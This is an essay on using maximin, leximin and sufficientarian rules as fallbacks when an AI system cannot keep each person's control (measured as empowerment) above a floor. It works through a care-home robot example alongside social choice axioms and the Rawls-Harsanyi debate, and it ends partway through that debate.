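# Maximin and Leximin as Fallback Rules When an AI Cannot Keep Everyone's Control Above a Floor

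## Control floors and what happens when they cannot all be met

An AI system such as a household robot, a scheduling assistant or a hospital's software changes what everyone around it is able to do. Its designers might therefore require it to leave each person at least a set amount of control over their own future, called that person's floor. Sometimes no available option meets everyone's floor, and the system needs a fallback rule for choosing among options that all fail the requirement. Two natural candidates are maximin and leximin, which philosophers and economists developed for questions about justice and the distribution of goods. Maximin selects the option under which the worst-off person does as well as possible. Leximin starts the same way, then breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

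Control here means how far a person's own actions determine what happens next. It differs from getting what one wants, since a patient whose nurse guesses every wish correctly may be content but control almost nothing.

### Helping without knowing what people want

The more familiar way to build a helpful assistant is to have it infer a person's goal and then help with that, which works well when the guess is right. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when it is wrong. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and an assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person was heading. When the assistant had to decide between two possible destinations, one of them correct, the person always arrived, after 2.57 steps on average. When the assistant's list left out the true destination, the person arrived in 55% of trials.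 When the list included every square on the grid, the person arrived in 50% of trials.

The failures happened when the assistant moved a block onto the person's true destination. The person would stop beside the block, and standing still gave the assistant no further evidence about where they wanted to go. A different assistant, which ignored goals and tried to keep as many future situations as possible within the person's reach, succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps. Protecting control was therefore somewhat slower, but it protected against a confident wrong guess. Guessing the person's goal was still better when the list of possible goals was short and correct.

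Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an assistant that forms no beliefs about people's actual goals, because goals change and behavior doesn't reliably reveal them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, worry about a different problem, which would remain even if an AI system inferred people's goals perfectly. The system can influence what people intend, and it could then serve those intentions faithfully while steadily narrowing people's options. Mitelut et al. therefore want the preservation of human agency to be an objective separate from reward, with a penalty for losing agency.

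### Measuring control in bits

Much of this work measures control by empowerment, a quantity that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It comes from information theory. The idea is to treat a person's actions as messages and the world as the line that carries them. If an observer saw only the later state of the world, how much could they learn about which action the person took? For a person in state *s*,

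$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s), \qquad I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s).$$

Here *A* is the person's action or sequence of actions, *S′* is the state some number of steps later, and *p(a)* is a probability distribution over the available actions. *H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The mutual information *I* is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, count only effects that the agent can perceive, so under their definition a change that a person cannot perceive adds nothing to that person's control.

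A woman must leave a room by one of two doors, the left leading to the garden and the right to the kitchen. If she picks each door half the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where she will end up, and none once we know which door she took, so her control is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If both doors open onto the same corridor, she still has two actions, but her destination is never uncertain, so her control is 0 bits. If the doors lead to different places, but one time in ten a robot in the hallway gets in her way and she ends up in the other place, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after she chooses. Her control is then about 0.53 bits, even though she can still reach both places.

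According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment is zero bits if an agent's actions do nothing and log₂ *N* bits if the agent has perfect control over *N* distinguishable states. Each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes the agent can reliably choose among, so 2 bits amount to a choice among 4 outcomes, 4 bits among 16, and 5 bits among 32.

The "max" in the formula matters because people often have many ways of doing the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent chose evenly among all 100, the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. Maximizing puts half the probability on the action with the different effect and gives 1 bit, which is right for two distinct outcomes. The formula does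 not predict what anyone will do. In an example from *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017), an agent at the top of a cliff may value having the option of jumping off without ever taking it.

Someone also has to choose how many steps ahead the robot looks. With a short horizon, it can detect that it is standing in a doorway, but it will miss slower effects, such as a restriction today that leaves people with more control later. Salge and Polani compare such restrictions to environmental laws, and consider their method best suited to interactions with immediate consequences.

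### Why a floor and not a maximum

One reason to keep people's control above a floor rather than maximize it is that maximizing an imperfect measure tends to exploit its flaws. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface with enormous influence over things nobody cares about to one that lets the person attain every goal they might have. They do not claim that empowerment, or either of the two alternatives they compare it with, would be a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that maximizes empowerment to offer people as many options as it can, including far more than they can choose among without making mistakes.

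The other reason for using a floor is that the robot has other aims. Salge and Polani considered ranking a human's empowerment strictly above those aims, but saw that the robot would then never pursue them, because it could almost always do some small thing to raise the human's empowerment a little further. With a floor, the robot can turn to other tasks, such as doing the laundry, once everyone is at or above the floor.

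Control floors have a close parallel in ethics in the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are really able to do and be. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply this approach to AI using minimum levels of basic capabilities. They point out that a person may value a plan of life that takes them below one of those minimums. That seems a good reason to treat a control floor as a constraint on the machine and not on the person. Someone who sleeps all afternoon hasn't broken any floor, as long as the options it protects were available to them.

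How well a control floor protects people depends on how control is measured. If channels count as outcomes, a television with 16 channels provides 4 bits of control, so a robot could meet a 4-bit floor by locking someone in a room with the television and its remote control. A floor removes the incentive to keep adding trivial options above the minimum, but not the incentive to use them to reach it.

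### When the floors conflict

A policy is a complete way of acting open to the system. Person *i* has control *cᵢ(π)* under policy *π*, and their floor is *fᵢ*. A policy is permissible if *cᵢ(π) ≥ fᵢ* for every person *i*, and the system can pursue its other aims among the permissible policies. The floors are jointly unsatisfiable when each person's floor is met by at least one policy but no single policy meets every floor. It is a different problem when no policy can meet one person's floor even on its own. For example, a man in a coma can't have 4 bits of control whatever the system does, so his floor has to be changed.

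Such conflicts arise easily because people share an environment and its resources. Salge and Polani describe control over a shared variable as a limited resource, so if one agent has full control of it, the other has none. For example, a thermostat with four settings gives 2 bits of control to whoever sets it and none to the person in the next chair. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work. In the paper's simulations, helping one user often reduced a bystander's control.

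Control floors can conflict even when people aren't competing for a single scarce object. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, model several agents acting at once, with each agent's actions reaching the others as noise. Noise lowers control for the same reason that the robot in the hallway did. The machine's own time and attention are also limited. During the hour a robot spends wheeling one resident around the garden, the others have to manage without it.

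Heitzig and Potham mention in passing that a robot could treat their aggregate of long-term human power as a constraint while optimizing something else, but that this might make the problem infeasible.

### The care home

To compare the rules, we can imagine a robot that looks after three care home residents, Ines, Omar and Ruth, for an afternoon. Ines and Omar need its help to get about. Ruth walks unaided, but she needs the garden door open to go anywhere interesting. The home has set a control floor of 4 bits for each resident, which means a reliable choice among 16 outcomes. The robot has four policies to choose from.

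| Policy | What the robot does | Ines | Omar | Ruth | Floors met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes equal rounds, keeps the garden door shut | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 2 | Makes the same rounds, opens the garden door | 2 | 2 | 5 | Ruth |
| 3 | Stays with Omar, opens the garden door | 1 | 4 | 5 | Omar, Ruth |
| 4 | Takes Ines wherever she likes, locks the ward while it is away | 4 | 1 | 1 | Ines |

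Each floor can be met on its own. Policy 4 meets Ines's, policy 3 meets Omar's, and policies 2 and 3 both meet Ruth's. But policy 4 is the only one that gives Ines 4 bits, and it leaves Omar and Ruth with 1 bit each, so no policy meets all three floors and the robot needs a fallback rule.

The conflict depends on how high the home set the floors. If they were 2 bits each, policies 1 and 2 would both be permissible and the robot would need no fallback rule. The floors also apply to every afternoon, not to an average. If the robot alternated between policies 3 and 4 from day to day, somebody would be down to 1 bit each day, even though the averages (2.5 bits for Ines, 2.5 for Omar and 3 for Ruth) look better than policy 1.

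### Applying maximin and leximin

Maximin chooses a policy under which the lowest level of control is as high as possible:

$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximize } \min_i c_i(\pi).$$

The lowest levels under the four policies are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so policies 3 and 4 drop out. Policies 1 and 2 tie under maximin, so the robot could choose either.

Leximin first sorts each policy's levels from lowest to highest, ignoring whose they are. The four policies become (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 5), (1, 4, 5) and (1, 1, 4). It then compares two policies position by position from the left, and the policy with the higher number at the first difference wins. Policies 1 and 2 both have 2 in the first two positions, but in the third policy 2 has 5 and policy 1 has 2, so leximin selects policy 2. If the robot's options were only policies 3 and 4, the lowest levels would tie at 1, and policy 3 would win on the second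 position, 4 against 1. The full leximin ranking is therefore 2, 1, 3, 4.

The tie under maximin matters. Policies 1 and 2 differ only in that the garden door stays shut under policy 1, so Ruth loses 3 bits and nobody gains anything. Lowering the better off without benefiting anyone is known as levelling down. Maximin permits the robot to do this here, though it doesn't require it, whereas leximin rules it out.

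Policy 3 is the harder case. Moving from policy 2 to policy 3, Ines would lose 1 bit, going from 4 outcomes to 2, and Omar would gain 2 bits, going from 4 outcomes to 16 and reaching his floor. Two of the three residents would then have what the home promised them. A headcount rule, which chooses the policy that leaves the most people at or above their floors, would select policy 3. Maximin and leximin both rank policy 3 below policy 2, however much Omar would gain, because Ines would have less than anyone has under policy 2. People who disagree about these rules mostly disagree about whether this is admirable or perverse.

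Neither rule uses the floors once they cannot all be met. An alternative is to compare shortfalls, where a person's shortfall is how far they are below their floor, or zero if they are at or above it. Making the largest shortfall as small as possible, and then the next largest, also leads to policy 2 in the care home, since everyone there has the same floor. When floors differ, comparing levels and comparing shortfalls can favor different policies. Suppose one person has 2 bits of control and a floor of 2, while another has 3 bits and a floor of 6. The first has the lower level, but only the second has a shortfall, of 3 bits. A designer who asks for leximin therefore has to specify whether it compares levels or shortfalls.

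### Where the rules come from

Most people associate maximin with John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. He argued that they would accept inequalities in goods such as income only where these benefit the worst off. He meant this for the basic institutions of a society, so applying it to a robot's everyday decisions takes a further argument. The economist Amartya Sen proposed the tie-breaking extension in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). It is called leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, because it compares outcomes position by position, like alphabetical order. Researchers in fair division, the study of how to share goods or burdens among people with competing claims, also use leximin, in part because it never selects an outcome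 when another available one would make someone better off and no one worse off.

### Has anyone built such a fallback?

No published AI system appears to use maximin or leximin as a fallback for control floors. None turns up among research preprints, though a company could have an unpublished internal design.

The closest proposals to a maximin or leximin fallback for control come from Hibbard and from Heitzig and Potham. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an AI agent that acts to maximize the lowest utility that any human assigns to the outcome, and links the idea to Rawls. The agent would pursue this objective all the time, not only when floors fail, and the objective concerns utility rather than control. Hibbard also doubted that helping only the least contented would be politically realistic, and gave a milder version in which raising a low utility counts for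 more than raising a high one. Heitzig and Potham's objective does concern control, and gives extra weight to people who have little of it. They also sketch a rule that would permit an action only if aggregate human power is not expected to fall in the long run, but they don't specify what the robot should do if no action passes.

Other work has rarely considered several people, or has handled them differently. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) assume a single human but warn that practitioners must take care over whose empowerment they maximize. To reduce the harm to bystanders, Yang and colleagues tried adding the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weights. In the care home, such a sum would select policy 3, which totals 10 bits against 9 for policy 2, and would leave Ines with one bit.

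The evidence on how either rule would behave as a fallback must therefore come from related work: proofs about ways of ranking distributions, thought experiments, calculations, algorithms that compute leximin for other purposes, simulated agents trained on similar objectives, and studies of how people choose to divide things. None of this work closely matches the care home case. Theorems about welfare assume that someone has already measured it, and laboratory volunteers who split money between strangers are not deciding who gets to leave their room.

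## Formal results: the axioms behind leximin and behind rival rules

Economists have proved that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies three short axioms. A designer who wants the robot to act differently therefore has to say which axiom to give up. Similar theorems exist for several rival rules, including the headcount rule.

### Three axioms

The theorems concern rankings of lists of numbers. Economists usually read the numbers as levels of welfare, but the theorems apply equally to levels of control. Policy 3 in the care home becomes the list (1, 4, 5), which gives the levels of control for Ines, Omar and Ruth in that order. A ranking must compare every pair of lists and be transitive, so if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Below, *c* ≿ *d* means that list *c* is at least as good as list *d*, *c* ≻ *d* that it is strictly better, and *c* ∼ *d* that the two are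 equally good.

Anonymity requires the ranking to ignore who is at which level:

$$c \sim d \quad \text{whenever } d \text{ is a reordering of } c.$$

Strong Pareto requires it to count any gain that costs nobody anything:

$$c_i \ge d_i \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; c \succsim d, \qquad \text{and } c \succ d \text{ if also } c_j > d_j \text{ for some } j.$$

Hammond equity, which the economist Peter Hammond introduced in 1976, covers conflicts between two people. Suppose a choice affects only *i* and *j*, and *i* is worse off than *j* either way. Then the list that is better for *i* must be at least as good as the one that is better for *j*:

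$$d_i < c_i < c_j < d_j \text{ and } c_k = d_k \text{ for everyone else} \;\Rightarrow\; c \succsim d.$$

The size of the gain and the size of the loss appear nowhere in this condition.

Hammond proved that a ranking satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is leximin. A year later, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, published a version with a slightly stronger equity axiom, which ranks the list that is better for the worse-off person strictly higher. They called such considerations "extremist" and credited the argument to Hammond. Maximin satisfies anonymity and Hammond equity but fails strong Pareto, because it ranks policies 1 and 2 equally.

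The theorem also assumes that levels are all that matters about a policy. In *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, d'Aspremont (1985) shows how strong this assumption is with a parable from Amartya Sen. A tax lowers a rich person's welfare from 10 to 8 and raises a poor person's from 4 to 7. Elsewhere, a cheerful motorcyclist falls into a ditch and drops from 10 to 8, while a miserable pedestrian who enjoys the sight rises from 4 to 7. A ranking based only on levels has to treat the tax and the accident alike. In the care home, such a ranking can't distinguish whether Omar has 1 bit because the robot is busy elsewhere or because the robot locked him in.

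### The proof in the care home

Policy 2 gives the list (2, 2, 5) and policy 3 gives (1, 4, 5). We can see why the axioms rank policy 2 higher by comparing both lists with (1.5, 1.9, 5), which no available policy produces.

Going from policy 3 to this list, Ines rises from 1 bit to 1.5, Omar falls from 4 to 1.9, and Ruth stays at 5. Ines has less than Omar before and after, so by Hammond equity the new list is at least as good as policy 3. Going on to policy 2, Ines and Omar both rise to 2 and nobody loses, so by strong Pareto policy 2 is strictly better than the new list. Transitivity does the rest:

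$$(2,\,2,\,5) \succ (1.5,\,1.9,\,5) \succsim (1,\,4,\,5).$$

The general proof in d'Aspremont's survey uses an intermediate list in the same way. The example needs this list because Hammond equity, as stated, applies only if Ines remains below Omar, and policy 2 makes them equal. Even if Hammond equity did apply, it would show only that policy 2 is at least as good, not that it is better.

The same argument would hold if Omar had 40 bits under policy 3, a choice among about a trillion outcomes, and if Ines gained only a hundredth of a bit.

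One might hope that an axiom about two people has little to say when one person's interests conflict with those of many. Policy 1, at (2, 2, 2), is worse than policy 3 for both Omar and Ruth and better only for Ines, and yet the axioms rank it higher. We apply Hammond equity to Ines and Omar, then to Ines and Ruth, and finish with strong Pareto:

$$(1,\,4,\,5) \precsim (1.3,\,1.9,\,5) \precsim (1.6,\,1.9,\,1.8) \prec (2,\,2,\,2).$$

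Ines's single bit justifies two losses here, and it could be divided into a thousand slices to justify a thousand. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) proves the general result that if a social choice rule ranks all conceivable lists and is equitable whenever only two people are affected, it must be equitable in the same sense for any number. d'Aspremont notes that people object to leximin because it would reject an enormous gain for many to prevent an almost imperceptible loss for the worst off. Limiting the equity requirement to two-person conflicts does not answer this objection, because the requirement for larger conflicts follows from the two-person one.

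### What a critic has to reject

Anonymity and strong Pareto eliminate policies 1 and 4 without Hammond equity. Policy 2 gives everyone at least as much as policy 1 and gives Ruth more. It also beats policy 4, because (4, 1, 1) reordered as (1, 1, 4) is below (2, 2, 5) in every position. So the only dispute is whether the robot should choose policy 2 or policy 3.

Rejecting anonymity doesn't help a critic who prefers policy 3, because the proof that policy 2 is better doesn't use that axiom. Rejecting strong Pareto would block the proof, but the critic would then have to deny that (2, 2, 5) is better than (1.5, 1.9, 5), even though two people gain and nobody loses. The remaining axiom, Hammond equity, seems to me the right one to reject for anyone who thinks the amounts at stake should count.

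A rule can reject Hammond equity and still favor equality. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle, a milder axiom, says that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes things no worse, provided the recipient gains what the donor loses and doesn't overtake the donor. It favors moving 1 bit from Omar to Ines, which turns (1, 4, 5) into (2, 3, 5). It doesn't favor policy 2 over policy 3, because there Omar loses 2 bits and Ines gains only 1.

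A critic could also object that the robot need not rank (1.5, 1.9, 5) because it is not on offer. That is true for a single afternoon, but a fallback rule also has to work on other afternoons, with options that nobody listed in advance, and it is hard to see how it could do so without ranking lists in general.

D'Aspremont and Gevers reach leximin by another route, without assuming Hammond equity. They suppose that we can tell who has more but not by how much, so applying the same increasing formula to everyone's level must leave the ranking unchanged. They add separability, which requires the ranking to ignore people whom the choice doesn't affect. Together with anonymity and strong Pareto, these assumptions imply that in conflicts of the kind Hammond equity covers, either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does. Ruling out the rule that always favors the better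 off leaves leximin. If we can instead compare gains but not levels, the plain sum is the only ranking left.

So a designer who trusts only the order of the levels cannot compromise between Ines and Omar. Measurements in bits appear to allow both kinds of comparison, although what "a bit more" means for two different people is open to question.

Separability matters in practice. Suppose a fourth resident is unconscious and has 0 bits whatever the robot does. The lowest level is then 0 under all four policies, so maximin ties them and gives the robot no guidance, while leximin still selects policy 2.

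A compromise rule that d'Aspremont takes from the economist Kevin Roberts has a similar problem. It scores each policy by a weighted average of the mean level and the lowest level:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{mean} + \alpha\cdot\text{lowest}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

With three residents, this rule ranks policy 2 above policy 3 when the lowest level gets more than a quarter of the weight. Once the unconscious man is included, the lowest level is the same under both policies, so the rule ranks them by the mean and selects policy 3 at any α below 1. The robot would then leave Ines with less because of someone it can't help either way.

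### Rules that use the floors

None of these axioms refers to the floors, but headcount and leximin on shortfalls do, as do two simpler rules. The total-shortfall rule minimizes the sum of all shortfalls, and the largest-shortfall rule minimizes the largest one but doesn't break ties. With every floor at 4 bits, the verdicts are as follows.

| Rule | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Choice |
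|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount (floors met) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total shortfall | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Largest shortfall | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Leximin on shortfalls | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 2 |
| Leximin on levels | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 5 | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 4 | 2 |

The rules that use floors all ignore control above the floor. Ruth's fifth bit makes no difference to any of them, so they fail strong Pareto. A designer could break the resulting ties using the robot's other aims or leximin on levels. But these rules handle the unconscious resident easily. Once the home sets his floor at 0, he has no shortfall and drops out of the comparison.

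Headcount and total shortfall agree here, but they can disagree. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) gives an example that, rescaled to a floor of 4 bits, compares (5, 0) with (3, 2). Headcount ranks (5, 0) higher because one person meets the floor, while total shortfall ranks (3, 2) higher because its shortfalls add up to 3 instead of 4. Moving 2 bits from the better-off person to the worse-off one turns (5, 0) into (3, 2), so headcount violates the Pigou-Dalton principle as well as Hammond equity.

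### The axioms behind headcount

Headcount is the simplest form of sufficientarianism, the view that justice is about people having enough. Alcantud and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms when each person's level has a fixed minimum and maximum. Two of the axioms are familiar ones, separability and a weak form of Pareto under which raising some people's levels without lowering anyone else's never makes the outcome worse.

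Their "prioritarian threshold" axiom requires that there be some level for which it is strictly better to have everyone exactly there than to have one person below it and all the others at any shared level, however high. Leximin satisfies this condition at every level, so the axiom can't separate the two rules.

The axiom "absolute individual improvement" separates leximin from headcount. It applies when one list is strictly better than another and one person is then raised to the maximum in the better list, while the same person's level in the other list changes in any way. The ranking of the two lists must not reverse. Leximin breaks this axiom. If 5 bits is the maximum, leximin ranks (2, 2, 5) above (1, 4, 5), where Ines is listed first and Omar second. Raising Ines to 5 in the better list gives (5, 2, 5), and setting her at 4 in the other gives (4, 4, 5). Leximin now prefers the second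 list because Omar's 2 is the lowest level in either. Headcount satisfies the axiom because it considers only whether each person has enough, not how Omar compares with Ines.

Alcantud and colleagues point out that absolute individual improvement can have extremely unequal consequences, and that anyone who finds one of the axioms unacceptable should reject the rule. They don't offer the axioms as a defense of headcount.

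They also describe a variant with two thresholds, which first counts the people above the lower one and uses the higher one to break ties. This changes the answer in the care home if the lower threshold is 2 bits and the upper one is 4. Policies 1 and 2 keep all three residents at or above the lower threshold, while policy 3 keeps only two. Policy 2 then wins the tie because it puts Ruth above the upper threshold. A designer who likes counting but dislikes Ines's outcome under policy 3 could add a second, lower threshold.

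Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive the headcount rule without assuming a threshold. Besides anonymity and separability, they need only one axiom, "sufficientarian judgment". Suppose everyone starts at the same level and a change to one person's position makes society strictly worse off. Under this axiom, no change to anyone else's position can then make society better off.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the ranking had three grades, low, middle and high, and two people start in the middle. Lowering one of them makes things worse. The new axiom then implies that raising the other from middle to high can't help. But separability implies that it must help, since moving someone from middle to high counts as an improvement whatever anyone else has. So the ranking can have at most two grades, which amount to "enough" and "not enough".

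Chambers and Ye then weaken the axiom so that other people's gains may count for something but may never fully make up for the original loss. With two people, the only rankings that satisfy this weaker axiom, anonymity, and separability are forms of leximin. Headcount and leximin are therefore more alike than their different results for policy 3 suggest, since under both rules one person's gain cannot compensate for another's fall from equality.

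### Priority to everyone below the floor

One family of rules falls between counting people and looking only at the very worst off. These rules give absolute priority to everyone below a threshold and allow trade-offs among them. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, derive such a family from ten axioms. Several deal with populations of different sizes, which don't arise in the care home. The central axiom, absolute priority, requires that if one policy is better for the people below the threshold, it is better overall. People at or above the threshold matter only when there is a tie below it. The other axioms include anonymity, strong Pareto, a principle favoring transfers from better off to worse off below the threshold, and continuity on each side of the threshold separately.

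The resulting rules transform the shortfall of each person below the threshold so that larger shortfalls count more than proportionally, then add up the results. If the transformation is squaring, the totals are 12, 8, 9 and 18 for policies 1 to 4, so the robot chooses policy 2, although the plain total favored policy 3. Unlike leximin, the squared rule takes into account how many people gain. Moving from policy 2 to policy 3 adds 5 to Ines's squared shortfall and removes 4 from Omar's. If a second resident stood to gain as much as Omar, the move would remove 8 in total, which is more than the 5 it adds, and the robot would choose policy 3.

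The family also allows a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold, added to the transformed shortfall. In the care home, a penalty above 1 makes the squared rule select policy 3 again, which leaves one person below the floor instead of two. As the penalty grows, the rule approaches headcount. Bossert and colleagues show that a further axiom, which favors transfers that take the donor from above the threshold to below it, excludes headcount even as a limiting case.

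These rules look like the most natural formal match for control floors. They use the floor, satisfy strong Pareto, and let the designer decide how much a deep shortfall counts against several shallow ones. However, the axioms don't determine which transformation to use, so someone has to choose it.

### Three families of rankings

A more recent theorem covers most of these rankings in a single framework. In *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, a working paper from Hitotsubashi University, Nakada and Sakamoto (2024) ask which rankings satisfy the standard axioms of anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and the Pigou-Dalton principle when continuity is required only between neighboring thresholds.

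They call a level a threshold if, when everyone is at it, lowering one person even slightly makes things worse, no matter how much another person gains. In the care home, a threshold at 2 bits would mean that when everyone has 2 bits, no gain for Omar could justify taking Ines below 2.

The number of thresholds determines the family:

- With no thresholds, the ranking is generalized utilitarian. It puts each person's level through an increasing function and adds up the results. (In the "weak" version, some other rule may break ties between equal sums.)
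- With some thresholds, it is multi-threshold sufficientarian. It adds up transformed levels within each band between thresholds and compares the bands in order, starting with the lowest.
- With thresholds so dense that there is one between any two levels, it is leximin.

Rules in the generalized utilitarian family can rank the same policies differently. Adding up plain bits or their square roots favors policy 3 over policy 2. Adding up logarithms produces an exact tie, because 2 × 2 = 1 × 4. Adding up −1/*c* for each person's control *c* favors policy 2. A designer can therefore protect Ines in this case without any thresholds. The aggregate that Heitzig and Potham propose for human power also gives low levels extra weight.

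Nakada and Sakamoto conclude that utilitarian and leximin rankings differ only in their degree of continuity. A designer who accepts their theorem's axioms therefore has to decide at which levels, if any, a tiny loss to someone below should outweigh every possible gain to someone above. The floor is an obvious candidate, but a level such as 2.37 bits is much harder to justify. The theorem does not cover several rules discussed here, because headcount and maximin fail strong Pareto and Roberts's weighted average fails separability. Some economists reject separability anyway because it prevents a ranking from taking account of relative inequality.

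### What discontinuity costs

Suppose a rug in the hallway slows the robot slightly, so that policy 2 gives Ines 1.999 bits instead of 2. The list for policy 2 is now (1.999, 2, 5) and the list for policy 1 is (2, 2, 2), so leximin switches to policy 1. The garden door stays shut and Ruth goes from 32 outcomes to 4, while Ines gains a thousandth of a bit. A robot that estimates control from a model of the building will often be wrong by more than that.

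The rug raises policy 2's total shortfall only from 4 to 4.001, still well below policy 1's total of 6, so the total-shortfall rule's ranking doesn't change. Leximin on shortfalls does switch its ranking, just as leximin on levels does.

Formally, a ranking is continuous if an "at least as good as" comparison that holds all the way along a converging sequence of lists also holds at the limit. Leximin fails this condition when Ines's level under policy 2 rises towards 2 through 1.9, 1.99, 1.999 and so on. It ranks policy 1 strictly higher at every step, but policy 2 strictly higher at the limit. Maximin, which is continuous, also prefers policy 1 at every step but ranks the two policies equally at the limit.

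So continuity alone wouldn't have saved Ruth's garden. Maximin also gives each policy a score, its lowest level, and policy 2 scores only 0.001 below policy 1. A designer can tell the robot to accept any policy within 0.01 of the best score and then consider everyone else.

Leximin cannot be represented by a single numerical score. If it could, then with two people, the list (*x*, *x* + 2) would need a higher score than (*x*, *x* + 1) for every level *x*, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different values of *x* could not overlap, because leximin ranks both lists with the higher *x* above both lists with the lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more values of *x* than there are fractions. We can always number a finite menu of policies in leximin order, but those numbers don't measure how close two policies are.

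Adding a tolerance to leximin doesn't work well either. Suppose the robot treats levels within 0.1 bits of each other as equal and compares three policies for two people. A gives (2.00, 3), B gives (1.92, 4) and C gives (1.84, 5). B beats A because their lower levels count as equal and B's higher level is greater. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their lower levels, 2.00 and 1.84, are more than 0.1 apart, so the ranking is cyclic. Rounding every level to the nearest tenth avoids the cycle, but then a tiny change in a level can change the ranking if it changes the rounded value.

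Alcantud and colleagues doubt that continuity is always desirable, because a threshold may mark a real change in how strong our reasons are to help someone, and the ranking should then jump. This is a reasonable defense of a jump at the floor if the home chose 4 bits because a resident needs that much to get through an ordinary afternoon. Headcount jumps at the floor, though it can be fragile too. If Omar had 3.99 bits under policy 3, that policy would meet only Ruth's floor and would tie with policies 2 and 4. Leximin jumps at every level, including levels that nobody considered important.

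## Thought experiments for and against putting the worst off first

Given the axioms, the choice between policies 2 and 3 depends only on whether a worse-off person should win every conflict with a better-off one, however much each has at stake. This can't be proved either way, and philosophers and economists have argued about it mostly through imagined cases. Many of the best-known cases come from the dispute over Rawls.

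### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, a situation he calls the original position. Nobody there knows their class, social status or share of natural assets such as intelligence and strength. They don't even know what they value in life. Since nobody can tailor the principles to their own circumstances, Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair.

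The parties have to choose under uncertainty, and Rawls argued that they would judge each set of principles by the worst position it might put them in. He recommended maximin only for a chooser who has no good basis for estimating probabilities, who cares little about getting more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and whose other options might be intolerable. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, argues that the original position fits this description well. His principles guarantee equal basic liberties and a satisfactory minimum, which the parties would not want to gamble with, whereas maximizing utility might sometimes justify violating people's liberties.

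The argument leads to what Rawls called the difference principle, under which economic inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Sen objected that the principle violates strong Pareto. According to *Original Position Arguments*, the philosophers Derek Parfit and Philippe Van Parijs both think Rawls's reasoning better supports a leximin version.

The difference principle has a narrow scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that it covers income, wealth and positions of power and responsibility. Rawls counted these among the "primary goods" that people need whatever their plans in life. The principle applies to a society's economic institutions, and only within the limits set by equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

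Rawls later accepted that maximin reasoning alone could not justify even this much. A society could instead protect basic liberties, guarantee everyone a decent minimum, and maximize average utility above that minimum. Nobody in it would face an intolerable outcome, so one of the conditions for using maximin fails. Rawls argued against this alternative mainly by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off.

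Much like a robot with control floors, that rival society gives everyone a minimum and then pursues other aims. So by Rawls's account, the maximin argument is weak as long as the robot can keep everyone's control above the floor.

### Harsanyi's reply

The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar thought experiment before Rawls, accepted the veil of ignorance but objected to using maximin behind it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome is a poor job in one case and death in the other, so maximin selects the New York job unless the risk of a crash is exactly zero. Harsanyi points out that anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street.

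He proposed that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize their expected utility, which means choosing the society with the highest average utility. In the care home, someone with a one-in-three chance of being each resident would compare

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,[u(2)+u(2)+u(5)] \quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac{1}{3}\,[u(1)+u(4)+u(5)],$$

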